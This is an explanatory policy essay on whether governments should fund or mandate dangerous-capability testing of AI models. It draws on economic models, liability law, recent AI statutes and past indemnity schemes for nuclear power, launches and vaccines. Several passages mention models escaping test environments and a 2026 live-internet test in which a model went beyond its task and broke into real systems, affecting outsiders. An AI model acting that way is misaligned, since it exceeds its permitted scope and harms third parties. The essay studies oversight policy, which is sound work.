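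In the published version, the bank measures each profit against the known average, so a disastrous loan raises its estimate. The bank also gives its starting belief more weight when that belief rests on more past credit records. If the starting belief counts as one loan, the published formulas give two subsidised loans and a total of about 2.9 in cash, again using average squared deviations. If it counts as 20 loans, they give 31 subsidised loans and a total of about 29. The bank can be equally wrong in both cases, but it needs ten times as much money in the second because it is more confident. The theorem holds for any amount of confidence, so a regulator cannot use it to set a budget.

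The paper's assumption that group B is creditworthy also matters. The regulator can run the scheme without knowing whether this is true, because the payment depends only on the bank's current estimate (which the regulator has to trust, even though a higher estimate brings a larger payment). But it cannot know whether the scheme will end. Suppose the bank was right that σB is 5. Under the 2025 updating rule, the average path of the subsidy still starts at 3.87 and falls to 1.46 after one loan, so a regulator that looked only at the first two payments would think the scheme was working. The subsidy then rises to 2.36 and 2.77 and moves back towards 3.87, where it stays permanently.

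Bouyamourn and Tolbert also wrote in 2025 that any distribution with more extreme outcomes than the normal one would lead to similar conclusions. This is wrong for the escape result, and the published version omits the claim. Learning from the sample variance works only if the true variance is finite. It is infinite if, for example, each doubling in the size of a loss makes it no more than four times as rare. The bank's estimate then never settles, because eventually a loss arrives that outweighs everything before it, and the subsidy jumps along with the estimate. The bank could still learn how often it loses more than 4 by counting, but the proof uses a different method, so counting would need its own analysis.

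The trap also depends on the bank having to make a full loan or none. In the example, if the bank could lend group B a little under half the usual amount, it would stay within its rule even with its mistaken estimate. Its results would vary in the same way on a smaller scale, and after enough small loans it would learn that it could safely make full ones. The published version says that banks could learn through deliberate experiments if their loss limits allowed it, but the model does not include smaller loans. This kind of subsidy makes more sense for decisions that are hard to try on a small scale, as some AI tests may be.

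In an extension in the published version, the bank can distinguish applicants with complete files from those without. It lends to members of group B with complete files and learns how variable their repayments are, but it learns nothing about the others, who still have to borrow from the expensive bank. The regulator therefore has to subsidise loans to the applicants the bank would otherwise refuse.

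Finally, in the model, the spread of profits from group B is the same whether or not the bank has a guarantee. This rules out moral hazard, because the bank cannot check applicants less carefully once someone else covers its losses.

### When nobody knows which choice is right

Wang and Huang (2018), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, study a similar trap without assuming that the neglected option is a good one. In their model, a shop wants its customers to try different products. Each customer buys once and picks whatever has the best record so far, so the shop has to offer discounts to get anyone to try the rest. Suppose one product satisfies 90% of buyers and another only 10%, but by bad luck the early results are reversed. To sell the better product, the shop then has to offer a discount worth 80% of the value of a satisfied purchase.

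Since the shop doesn't know which products have merely been unlucky, it has to keep checking. Wang and Huang prove that if it wants to keep the losses from poor choices low, there are cases in which its total spending on discounts must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of customers. Logarithmic growth is slow, only doubling between a thousand customers and a million, but it never stops. Bouyamourn and Tolbert's subsidy can stop because they assume what the shop has to learn by offering discounts.

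*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) comes closer to a practical rule for when to stop a subsidy. In its model, firms hire one after another and share information on how past hires turned out. If the first few hires from a small minority happen to do badly, firms stop hiring from that group and their low estimate of its skill persists. The proposed subsidy for hiring a candidate equals the gap between the best estimate of that candidate's skill and the most optimistic estimate the data still allow. This gap shrinks as firms learn more about the group.

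If the subsidy continues for ever, its total grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of hires. Komiyama and Noda therefore end it once the gap falls below a set threshold, and prove that the total then hardly grows with the number of hires. Their rule depends mainly on how much firms know about the group, whereas the lending subsidy stops only when what the bank has learned is favourable. Stopping is safe because candidates differ. Even if firms still rate the minority a little too low, one of its members will sometimes be the best candidate, and hiring that person produces more data. In the lending model, the mainstream bank lends either to the whole group or to none of it, so if it refuses, its own lending produces no more data about the group.

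Tolbert also co-wrote *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2024), which finds that too much money can be as useless as too little. The paper builds on the philosopher Jennifer Morton's account of people who give up ambitious goals because others like them have done so. In its model, people choose in turn between an ambitious option and a modest one. Each has a private hint about which is better, correct with probability p, and can see what earlier people chose but not how it worked out. Once the modest option is two choices ahead, it is rational for everyone who follows to ignore their own hint and choose it too, even if the ambitious option is better.

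A large subsidy for the ambitious option makes everyone take it, so later people attribute that choice to the money and learn nothing from it. A very small subsidy changes nobody's choice. The right amount persuades only those whose own hint favours the ambitious option, so later people can infer each person's hint from their choice. If the better option is worth 100 and hints are correct 60% of the time, the first subsidy must be between about 20 and 54.

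Blum and colleagues show that the subsidy lasts, on average, for fewer than 4/(2p − 1) rounds, where p is the probability that a hint is correct. The average total subsidy is at most that number times the value of the better option. If hints are correct 60% of the time, the limit is 20 rounds. At 51%, the limit is 200, and in their simulations at that level the subsidy showed no sign of fading even with 1,000 people.

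The lending model does not have this upper limit on a useful subsidy, because the bank sees how its own loans turn out. If the regulator overpays, it wastes money but the bank still learns. If other banks could see only that a subsidised bank had lent to group B, they could not tell whether it had found the group to be safe or had lent only to get the subsidy.

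## Deciding between a temporary subsidy and a duty to test

The lending model's result applies to testing only if the developer is like the bank, which overestimates a risk that it would take if it knew the truth. Developers may refuse some tests because they make this mistake. But a developer may also refuse a test because it would lose more than it gained, and then the subsidy would have to be permanent. A government could instead require the test or run it itself.

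### From loans to tests

The parts of the model match up roughly as follows:

| Lending | Testing |
|---|---|
| A loan to group B | One run of a dangerous-capability test |
| The profit on the loan | What the developer gains (faults it can fix, a better defence in court) minus what it loses through fees, claims, bad publicity and delay |
| The largest loss the bank accepts | The largest loss the developer's board accepts |
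| The bank's inflated estimate of how much profits vary | The developer's inflated estimate of how badly a test can go |
| The subsidy or guarantee | The fund's cover |

The match is weakest in the second row. A loan that goes well benefits both the bank and the public. But the most useful test for the public may be one that finds a serious danger, because the developer can then fix the model or hold it back. For the developer, that same result means a delayed launch and a report that plaintiffs can use against it.

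*Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* assumes that the average loan to group B makes a profit. Suppose instead that it loses 1, and that the bank knows the true spread is 2. Lending to group B then cuts the bank's average total profit from 1 to 0. A guarantee just large enough to satisfy the bank's loss limit would pay out only about 0.06 on average, so the bank would still refuse. The regulator would have to pay at least 1 in cash for every loan, and would have to keep paying indefinitely because the bank has no mistaken belief to correct. A cheap guarantee works when a developer fears a rare disaster, but not when testing loses the developer money on average.

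A developer that runs a test also learns how risky the test is to run and how dangerous the model is. The fund can close once the developer knows how risky the test is, but the public mostly cares about how dangerous the model is. A developer could run thirty hacking tests without an accident, find every time that its model can break into a hospital network, and conclude that testing is safe but hurts its business.

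A developer that skips a test and releases the model still faces whatever danger the test would have found, whereas a bank cannot lose money on a loan it turns down. A developer that will not accept more than a 1% chance of losing over $100 million would refuse a test with an estimated 2.55% chance of such a loss. But if releasing the model untested carries a 4% chance of such a loss, the same limit forbids the release. A developer that applies its limit to the test but not to the release must have some other reason for refusing the test. Perhaps it expects outsiders to trace a testing accident to it easily, but not an attack carried out with the model a year later.

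### When the lesson expires

In the lending model the true spread never changes, so what the bank learns stays true. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and the next model may be better at escaping its test environment. If the developer's belief returns to its starting point with each new model, the fund has to pay the 6.6 from the lending example every time. Six AI models would cost about 40 in cash, or about 0.4 with guarantees.

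The fund's cost falls quickly if some of the learning carries over to the next model. If the developer keeps only what it learned from its first run, the fund pays 2.7 the next time. The number of runs per model also matters. The developer with the $100 million limit needed 30 tests without an accident, but a new model might arrive after only five, when the developer's estimate would have fallen from 2.55% to 2.24%.

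Lessons about the law should last longer than lessons about containment, because a court's ruling on how a jury may use a test report will still matter for the next model. But such a ruling may take years, while a developer can often find out within days whether a model escaped. The fund would therefore produce evidence soonest about the risk of escape, which changes more from model to model than the legal risk does.

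The developer may also learn that its fear was justified. In the lending example, suppose the true spread is 3, above the 2.65 limit for the bank to lend without a subsidy. The bank's estimate then settles near 3, and the subsidy has to continue indefinitely at about 0.58 per period. After twelve periods, it has cost more than the 6.6 that would have ended the trap if the true spread had been 2.

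Even so, the bank in this example makes an average profit of 1 on the loan, and it could use that profit to pay for a guarantee capped at 0.58, which would cost only about 0.03 per period. The bank therefore needs permanent insurance at a fair price, but no subsidy. A developer whose tests lose money on average could not pay for its own cover this way.

### Three reasons for refusing a test

Whether a fund can work depends on five amounts, all of them averages over the possible outcomes of a test. Let g be the developer's gain, f the loss it fears, and l the loss it should expect. Let b be the benefit to everyone else, and c the full cost to society, including harm to outsiders. The last amount can differ from l, because victims do not always receive compensation and because some of the developer's losses, such as punitive damages, are payments to other people. A refusal then falls into one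 of three groups:

- **The fear is exaggerated** (l < g < f). The developer would test if it knew the true risk.
- **The loss is real, but the public gains more** (g < l, and g + b > c). The developer is right to expect a loss, but society still wants the test.
- **The test is too dangerous** (g + b < c). Society is better off if nobody runs it in this form.

In a hypothetical example, a test would be worth $5 million to the developer and $60 million to the public, but the developer fears a loss of $20 million. If its expected loss is actually $2 million, temporary cover can work, because the developer will keep testing without cover once it has seen enough runs. If another developer or a government institute has already run the same test, the developer may be able to correct its estimate from their record of accidents and claims, at almost no cost and without subsidised runs.

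If the expected cost to both the developer and society is the full $20 million, the test is still well worth running. But a fund would have to pay the developer at least $15 million for every run, indefinitely. A legal duty would leave that cost with the company that profits from the model, much as car makers pay for their own crash tests. Continuing to pay is easier to justify for the first trials of a new kind of test, since every other developer can then use the design.

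If accidents raise the test's cost to society to $80 million, nobody should run it as it stands. Testers may be able to run it on a closed network or replace the dangerous part with a harmless task. A secure public laboratory might be able to handle tests that a company cannot. Some tests would still be too dangerous, such as asking a model to help make a real pathogen to see whether it can.

A designer should check for this danger first, because a developer may be willing to run a test that harms other people. If victims cannot trace the harm to the developer, l stays low no matter how large c becomes. A fund based only on the developer's losses might then pay for a test that does more harm than good.

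### Whether liability already encourages testing

A duty to test would be unnecessary if the threat of lawsuits made developers test voluntarily. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) examines how liability rules affect people who can investigate a danger before deciding how careful to be. According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, strict liability leads people to find out as much as they should and to take the right amount of care. Whether negligence does so depends on the details of the rule.

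Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model will do $30 million of harm on average, and an ordinary one $2 million. A safeguard costs $10 million and prevents all the harm. Without a test, the safeguard is not worth buying, since the average harm is only $7.6 million. With a test, the developer can buy the safeguard only for a dangerous model, and the average combined cost of harm and safeguards falls to $3.6 million. The test is worth $4 million to society. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm, so the test is worth the same amount to the developer.

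Under a negligence rule, a developer's incentive to test depends largely on how the court treats developers that did not test. If the court considers only whether the developer acted reasonably given what it knew, the developer can skip both the test and the safeguard and owe nothing. Testing would cost it $2 million on average, because it would have to buy the safeguard whenever the result was bad, so it is better off not testing.

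The incentive reverses if the court decides that the developer should have known. Skipping the test then costs $6 million on average, because the developer must pay for the harm whenever the model turns out to be dangerous. Testing still costs $2 million, not counting the price of the test itself, so the developer would pay up to $4 million for the test.

A negligence rule can even encourage too much investigation, as Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 paper. If the safeguard prevents only $18 million of the $30 million in harm, the test is worth just $1.6 million to society but still $4 million to the developer, because a developer that has taken reasonable care does not have to pay for the remaining harm.

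Strict liability looks much better here than it does to Ramakrishnan, who warns that it could make developers even less willing to test. The disagreement comes largely from an assumption about courts. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, who extend Shavell's model, assume that courts work perfectly, so a victim can always prove the case. Suppose instead that victims can always prove their case with a test report, but only half the time without one. Under strict liability, skipping the test then costs the developer $3.8 million and testing costs $3.6 million. The developer therefore gains only $0.2 million from testing, while society still gains $4 million.

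Insurance can further weaken the incentive to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that someone who dislikes risk may prefer to buy insurance priced for the average danger, without finding out whether their own activity is more dangerous than that. A fund should therefore pay only for losses from tests that a developer has run.

### The case for a duty

Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of damage. Spending an extra $40 million on safety would cut the chance of this from 1% to 0.5%, reducing the expected damage by $1 billion. But bankruptcy limits the developer's own loss to $5 billion, so under strict liability the precaution saves it only $25 million on average, less than the $40 million it costs. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is severe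 under both strict liability and negligence, but less so under negligence, because a careful developer may win the lawsuit.

Ramakrishnan suggests four penalties that legislatures could consider. A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harmful incident. It would also pay extra if it had not regularly employed competent, independent investigators to look into risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors would be personally liable if the company had employed no such investigators. A developer could also be penalised for leaving out a safety precaution that a comparable company used, if the precaution could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

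The penalty for not using independent investigators comes closest to a duty to test, because it applies to risks as well as past incidents. Extra damages can also make up for weak evidence. In the example where victims of an untested model win only half the time, doubling their damages raises the developer's cost of not testing from $3.8 million to $7.6 million, which makes the test worth $4 million to the developer again.

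But Ramakrishnan's extra damages apply only when the victim wins. If the victim cannot prove that the model caused the harm because the developer never ran the test, the developer owes no damages that could be doubled. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability could fully correct the incentive not to know, and therefore calls for laws that require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, and that give officials or independent firms the power to check their work before anyone is harmed. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but writes in the 2026 article that they are now emerging.

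Competition strengthens the case for intervention. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release a product immediately or test it first. An unsafe product can cause a catastrophe, and the firm that released it pays for only part of the harm. The firm that releases first wins a larger market share. Because neither firm wants to release second, both may release immediately, even if testing would show perfectly whether the product is safe and immediate release would lose money in the short run.

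A fund that covered testing accidents would not affect this race, because the firms do not fear an accident. A duty to test that applied to both firms would remove most of the advantage of skipping the test. Choi and colleagues likewise conclude that direct regulation may be justified, though their model does not always predict a race. If testing reveals little and the two products are similar, each firm may wait for the other to release first and learn from what happens.

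A duty to test may also make a bad result slightly less damaging in court. A developer that tests voluntarily can look as if it already suspected a problem, but nobody can infer that from a test that every developer must run. The result would still be evidence, so developers would comply but still fear what the test might find.

### What current laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before making a new model available, sending catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the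 approach "very light-touch". Newsom had vetoed a much broader bill in 2024.

Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If its framework says it will run a certain test before every release, the developer breaks the law by skipping that test.

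But the developer writes the promise, and the law does not name a test, set a minimum number of runs or require an outsider to carry them out. It may encourage vague promises, since a specific one is easier to break. The state receives a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from a model's internal use, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, so a developer that assesses little has little to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would not deter a company that expects a test result to cost it $100 million in court.

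New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar on this point. As Ramakrishnan describes it, large developers must adopt written safety and security protocols to prevent "critical harm", which includes serious crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human involvement. Developers must put their protocols into practice, including any tests they contain, but a duty to have a protocol is weaker than a duty to run a particular test.

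Illinois goes further in checking what developers do. Its SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find that a developer has broken its own rules, but the developer may still pass without running a particular test if neither its rules nor the audit standard requires it.

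The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a real duty to test, because a developer cannot meet its testing requirements just by publishing a plan. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, to find and reduce systemic risks.

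Even the EU law, which requires developers to test their largest models, does not list the tests. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail and asks developers to use independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. A developer can still argue that a test it fears is not part of the state of the art.

### Testing by public bodies

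A government can also run the test itself. A public institute has no launch date or sales to protect, and it can employ people with secret knowledge of weapons that a company should not have. It can also run the same test on several companies' models, which makes the results easier to compare.

In 2026, tests with live internet access by Britain's AI Security Institute showed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 would go beyond its task, but they also affected outsiders, and the institute has since restricted such testing. Moving a test to a public body changes who bears the loss and who decides whether to continue, but it doesn't make the test safe unless that body also has better containment.

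Public testing also depends on access, and under a voluntary scheme like the American one, developers can refuse the test they fear most. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can therefore test a model even if the developer objects, though evaluators new to a model will usually know it less well than its developers do.

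Public testing also doesn't remove developers' fear of creating evidence against themselves. If the institute tells the developer about a danger, a plaintiff may be able to prove that the developer knew. If the institute keeps the result to itself, the developer can't fix the model. Telling the developer is clearly better for public safety, so public testing helps most with tests that developers refuse for other reasons, such as accidents, cost or secret knowledge.

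### Objections to a duty

A law can require only tests that somebody has already thought of. If a legislature had listed hacking exercises in 2024, it would probably have chosen ones that the best models now complete easily. Developers would still be paying to run them and learning almost nothing. Legislatures are also slow. California took a year to go from its vetoed bill to SB 53, and a developer can release several models in that time.

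Lawmakers can avoid some of this by letting an agency maintain the list. They can also refer to the state of the art, as the EU does, so that the duty changes as testing improves. Although a precise list soon goes out of date, it is easier to enforce than a flexible duty, because a developer can dispute what the state of the art requires.

Minimal compliance is a harder problem to solve. A dangerous-capability test measures what testers manage to get out of a model, so a half-hearted attempt gives a reassuring result. A developer that fears the result of a required test can use inexperienced testers and truthfully report that they found nothing. A duty should therefore specify how independent the testers must be, how much time and access they get, and whether the model's safeguards are off. A fund has the same problem to some extent, but a developer that has asked for cover at least has some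 wish to see the result.

A duty to test can also force developers to run a dangerous test. If a law in force in early 2026 had required hacking tests with live internet access, the developers and the British institute would have needed permission to stop the tests when models began breaking into real systems. Lawmakers would have to exempt tests that nobody can contain. A developer could abuse this exemption to avoid a test it simply doesn't want to run, so someone else should decide whether the exemption applies.

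These objections apply most strongly to a fixed list of tests that developers run themselves, and less to a law that lets an independent body choose tests, suspend them and check how well developers carry them out. Such a body would need expert staff, though, and would have to compete for them with the companies it supervised.

### Choosing between them

The choice should be made for each test separately, because the same developer may exaggerate one risk and judge another correctly. The order of the steps matters:

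1. Estimate the harm to outsiders. If it exceeds what the test could teach, change the test or move it to a facility that can contain it. If neither is possible, do not run it.
2. Look for earlier runs of the same test. If they show that the feared loss is unlikely, give the developer the record before offering it money.
3. Ask whether the developer would keep testing if it knew the true risk. If so, offer temporary cover.
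4. If the developer would still refuse, and the test has a settled design that others can repeat, require it. The duty should apply to all developers of similar models.
5. If the developer would still refuse but the test is new, or requires secret knowledge, have a public body run it or pay for it for as long as it remains useful.

The third step is the hardest because nobody knows the true risk at the start. The first payments can look the same whether the developer's fear is exaggerated or justified, as they did in the lending example. A fund should therefore announce in advance what will happen if the developer still needs cover when the trial period ends, so that the developer has no incentive to remain afraid.

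Combining a fund with a duty may often work better than using either alone. The fund could pay for the first runs of a new test at two or three developers, while an independent evaluator records the accidents, the costs and what the testers learned. If the test proved safe and useful, the regulator could then require it of all developers, and the fund could stop paying even if developers refused to continue voluntarily without payment. Legislators would no longer have to anticipate new tests. However, developers might not volunteer for the first runs if they expected a useful test to become compulsory.

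On present evidence, neither of the two tests discussed earlier is an obvious candidate for temporary cover. Hacking tests with live internet access fail at the first step until someone can contain the models reliably, so they should be run on closed networks or in secure public facilities. A laboratory trial of biological assistance passes that step easily, but a developer that refuses one probably fears a damaging report, and may well be right to. The trial has a known design and matters a great deal to the public, so it is better suited to a duty to test or a public laboratory.

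## Paying for harm done by a test: what indemnity schemes show

If a test harms an outsider, the fund has to decide who gets paid, how much, and what happens if the money runs out. The United States has answered these questions for nuclear plants, rocket launches, anti-terrorism technology and a mass vaccination. In each case, companies had warned that they could not bear the risk of a very large claim. The four schemes differ greatly in how they treat victims, and the evidence that companies would have refused to take part without protection ranges from good to almost nonexistent.

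### Nuclear power plants

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies were reluctant to build reactors. Insurers would cover only about $60 million of liability, and an accident could cost far more. The government promised to pay the next $500 million, and the Act capped the industry's total liability for one accident at about $560 million.

The amounts and the payers have changed since then. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, victims of an accident in 2025 would receive money from these sources, in order:

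1. The plant's owner has $500 million of private insurance for each site, for which it pays an average of about $1.5 million a year.
2. If that runs out, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the cost, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
3. If a court finds that claims may exceed both amounts, each owner can owe a further 5%, about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Beyond that the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

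The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the industry's available money at $16.3 billion. If an accident did $20 billion of damage, victims would depend on Congress for the other $3.7 billion. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* commits Congress to review such an accident and do whatever is necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly, but a future Congress would still have to vote for the money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as the scheme's third layer, which overstates what the law promises for large reactors.

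The industry's share would also arrive slowly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* cap owners' payments for one accident at $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the pool would produce about $2.3 billion in the first year and take more than six years to pay in full. In the meantime, the Commission would have to ask Congress either for an advance or for approval to borrow from the Treasury, and the owners would repay the money with interest. Owners show each year that they could pay their share of the $15 billion, for instance with a letter of credit or evidence of sufficient cash, rather than setting the money aside in advance.

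The Price-Anderson scheme covers injuries, damage to other people's property, and the living costs of people who have to evacuate. It does not cover damage to the nuclear plant itself, for which owners must buy at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance. After a major accident, victims do not have to prove fault, because the companies waive their legal defences. The Act also prohibits some awards of punitive damages. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommended that Congress clarify which awards are prohibited.

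Claims have been modest so far. Arceneaux and colleagues count 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018, for which insurers paid about $522 million, including expenses. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, accounted for $71 million of this, including $29 million in expenses. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living costs within days, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for the accident, and the liability scheme did not cover it. OpenAI's own costs after the Hugging Face break-in also seem to have been much larger than any outsider's claim.

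This record is weak evidence about the worst case. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, about 12 times what the American nuclear industry would have to pay for such an accident.

The government's share of the nuclear scheme was temporary. When the U.S. Supreme Court considered the Act in 1978, a $560 million accident would have cost insurers $140 million, the owners of 63 reactors $315 million, and the government $105 million. The industry's share grew as more reactors opened, and the government's share disappeared when the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982. The subsidy in the lending model is also temporary, but for a different reason. In the nuclear scheme, the government could withdraw because more companies were paying into the pool, without anyone having to find out how likely a major accident was.

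The cap on liability has lasted much longer. Congress expected the Act to run for ten years, but it now runs until the end of 2065.

The Act also covers reactors that nonprofit universities use for teaching. The university is responsible for the first $250,000 of liability, and the government covers up to $500 million above that. This may be a better precedent for an AI testing fund than the Act's coverage of power plants, since a teaching reactor earns the university little and the public benefits from what people learn. But an AI developer could afford to pay much more than the first $250,000.

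### Whether the nuclear industry needed the cover

Nuclear industry representatives told Congress in 1956 they would have to withdraw unless the law limited their liability. Similar claims have continued since. The American Nuclear Society thinks many suppliers would probably not have taken part without a limit, and the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) argues that most contractors could not risk government nuclear work without an indemnity. These groups may be right, but their members benefit from the protection, and neither statement includes an example of a project that went ahead because of it.

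The court case provides better evidence. Opponents of two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued to have the Act struck down. After four days of hearings, the trial judge found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the Act. The opponents needed this finding to show that the Act was harming them, so it was more than the industry's own request for help. The Supreme Court accepted the finding and upheld the Act, but it is still one judge's prediction about one company.

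Even a correct prediction would not prove that the cover was worth giving. The economist Anthony Heyes points out in Regulation (2002) that an activity does not deserve a subsidy merely because nobody would do it without one. Someone also has to show that the activity is worthwhile and that the market undervalues it. The public value of the results could justify subsidising dangerous-capability tests.

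### The hidden subsidy

A cap on liability is worth money to a reactor owner even if no accident happens, because the owner does not have to buy insurance for losses above the cap. That saving never appears in a government budget, and economists have disagreed widely about its size:

| Estimate | Annual subsidy per reactor |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Up to $33 million, in 2001 dollars |
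| Energy Information Administration | About $30 million, in 1991 dollars |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | About a tenth of Dubin and Rothwell's figure |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | About $600,000 |

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the cost of insuring liability above the cap by extrapolating from the premiums that owners paid for liability below it. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes used the same method but corrected a misreading of the insurance arrangements, which reduced the estimate to about a tenth. Grist reports an estimate from the Energy Information Administration that is close to Dubin and Rothwell's original figure.

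Heyes trusts neither his own estimate nor the one he corrected, because both assume that insurers know the true chance of a disaster and set their premiums accordingly. He argues that insurers know it no better than anyone else. The same problem would affect an attempt to price AI tests from the premiums of the first few policies.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* instead multiplies the probability of an accident by the damage it would do. It puts these at three accidents every 100 million years and $500 billion of damage per accident. But those numbers multiply to $15,000 a year, not $600,000, so either the explanation leaves something out or one of the figures is wrong. The office warns against reading its result as a precise estimate, and finds that a subsidy ten times as large would add only about 1% to the cost of nuclear power.

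After half a century of nuclear power, credible estimates of what the liability cap was worth differed by a factor of more than 50. It would be even harder to estimate how much the public gives away by capping AI developers' liability. A fund with a fixed amount of money has a clear advantage because its maximum cost is known from the start.

### Commercial rocket launches

American law has covered commercial launches in a similar way since 1988. Before a launch, the Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss an accident could reasonably be expected to cause, and the launch company must have insurance for that amount. For injuries to outsiders and damage to their property, the agency sets the estimate high enough that the chance of a larger loss should be below about one in ten million. The company never has to buy more than $500 million of this insurance, or more than the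 market offers at a reasonable price, and usually needs much less. Separate insurance, up to $100 million, covers damage to government property.

If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or more than $3 billion today. The president must first send Congress a compensation plan, and Congress must provide the money. The government does not pay if the company's wilful misconduct caused the accident. Above the government's limit, the launch company is liable again, so the law does not cap what victims can claim.

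Companies involved in a launch also have to waive claims against each other. If a rocket destroys the satellite it is carrying, the satellite's owner cannot sue the launch company and has to rely on its own insurance. This reserves the compulsory insurance for people who did not choose to take part.

No licensed launch is known to have led to a claim on the government's layer, and there is little evidence that launches depend on it. Launch companies have long argued that they would lose customers to foreign competitors without it, because China, France and Russia have offered more generous cover. That may be true, but a company can lose some business or charge higher prices and still launch rockets. The industry also grew for other reasons. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the government took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which gave private rockets a market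 just as the new law came in.

The launch scheme depends on an estimate of the probable loss, which the regulator can make because it knows the rocket's path, its fuel load and how many people live below. Nobody has comparable figures for a model that escapes onto the internet, where it can choose its next target and copy itself to another machine. An AI fund could adopt the launch scheme's order of payments, but not yet its method of calculating them.

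### Anti-terrorism technology still being tested

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies that sell technology for preventing or responding to terrorism, such as bomb detectors or security services. Sellers feared that if an attack got past their product, victims would sue them for everything the attackers had destroyed. Under the Act, the Department of Homeland Security can "designate" a technology and decide how much liability insurance the seller must carry. That amount becomes the most the seller can owe after an attack.

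The Act also prohibits punitive damages in these cases, sends the cases to federal court, and reduces awards by any amount victims receive from other sources, such as their own insurance. Certification, a stronger status, gives the seller a defence that can defeat the claim unless the seller misled the department when applying. The government contributes no money, so if the seller's insurance is too small, victims bear the rest of the loss.

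Under rules adopted in 2006, the department can also designate a technology that is still in development and needs more testing. This designation is the closest existing precedent for a testing fund. The protection normally lasts no more than 36 months. The department can restrict where and how the company uses the prototype, and withdraw the protection if it learns of a safety problem. A company could, for example, test a new detector at a few airports without risking bankruptcy if an attacker got past it.

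An AI fund could copy all three of those conditions, but it would need a different trigger. The SAFETY Act applies only to claims from an act of terrorism, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. It could protect the company if an attack occurred during the prototype detector's trial, but not if the detector caught fire and burned down a terminal. Nor would it normally protect a developer whose AI model broke into a hospital's network during a safety test. The proposed fund would mainly cover disasters like these, which the test itself causes.

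One of the department's criteria for judging an application is whether the technology would probably stay unused without protection. But the applicant supplies much of the answer and has an incentive to say it would, and the department weighs this criterion against several others. A list of designated technologies is therefore poor evidence that the Act brought them into use.

Courts have had little chance to interpret the Act. The most prominent dispute about its protection arose after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017. MGM Resorts, which owned the venue, argued that the Act barred victims' lawsuits because the concert's security company had a certification. The department had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM later agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million, and no court decided whether its argument was right. A developer's lawyers would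 notice that MGM settled despite claiming the protection.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

In February 1976, a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The government decided to vaccinate nearly the whole country before winter. The manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the programme. They worried about injuries caused by the vaccine and about the cost of defending lawsuits from people who fell ill by coincidence after being vaccinated.

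The manufacturers had made large quantities of vaccine but would not release it without protection from liability. In August, Congress passed a law that required anyone injured by the vaccine to claim against the government instead of the manufacturer or the clinic. The government could recover the money from a negligent manufacturer. Congress set no limit on total compensation, but victims could not receive punitive damages.

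Vaccinations began in October. In December, the government stopped them after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The government received more than 4,000 claims and paid about $90 million. Congress had originally provided $135 million for the programme itself. In 1978, the government agreed that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome would not have to prove negligence. They still had to prove that the vaccine had caused their illness, and the outcome of many lawsuits depended on whether they could.

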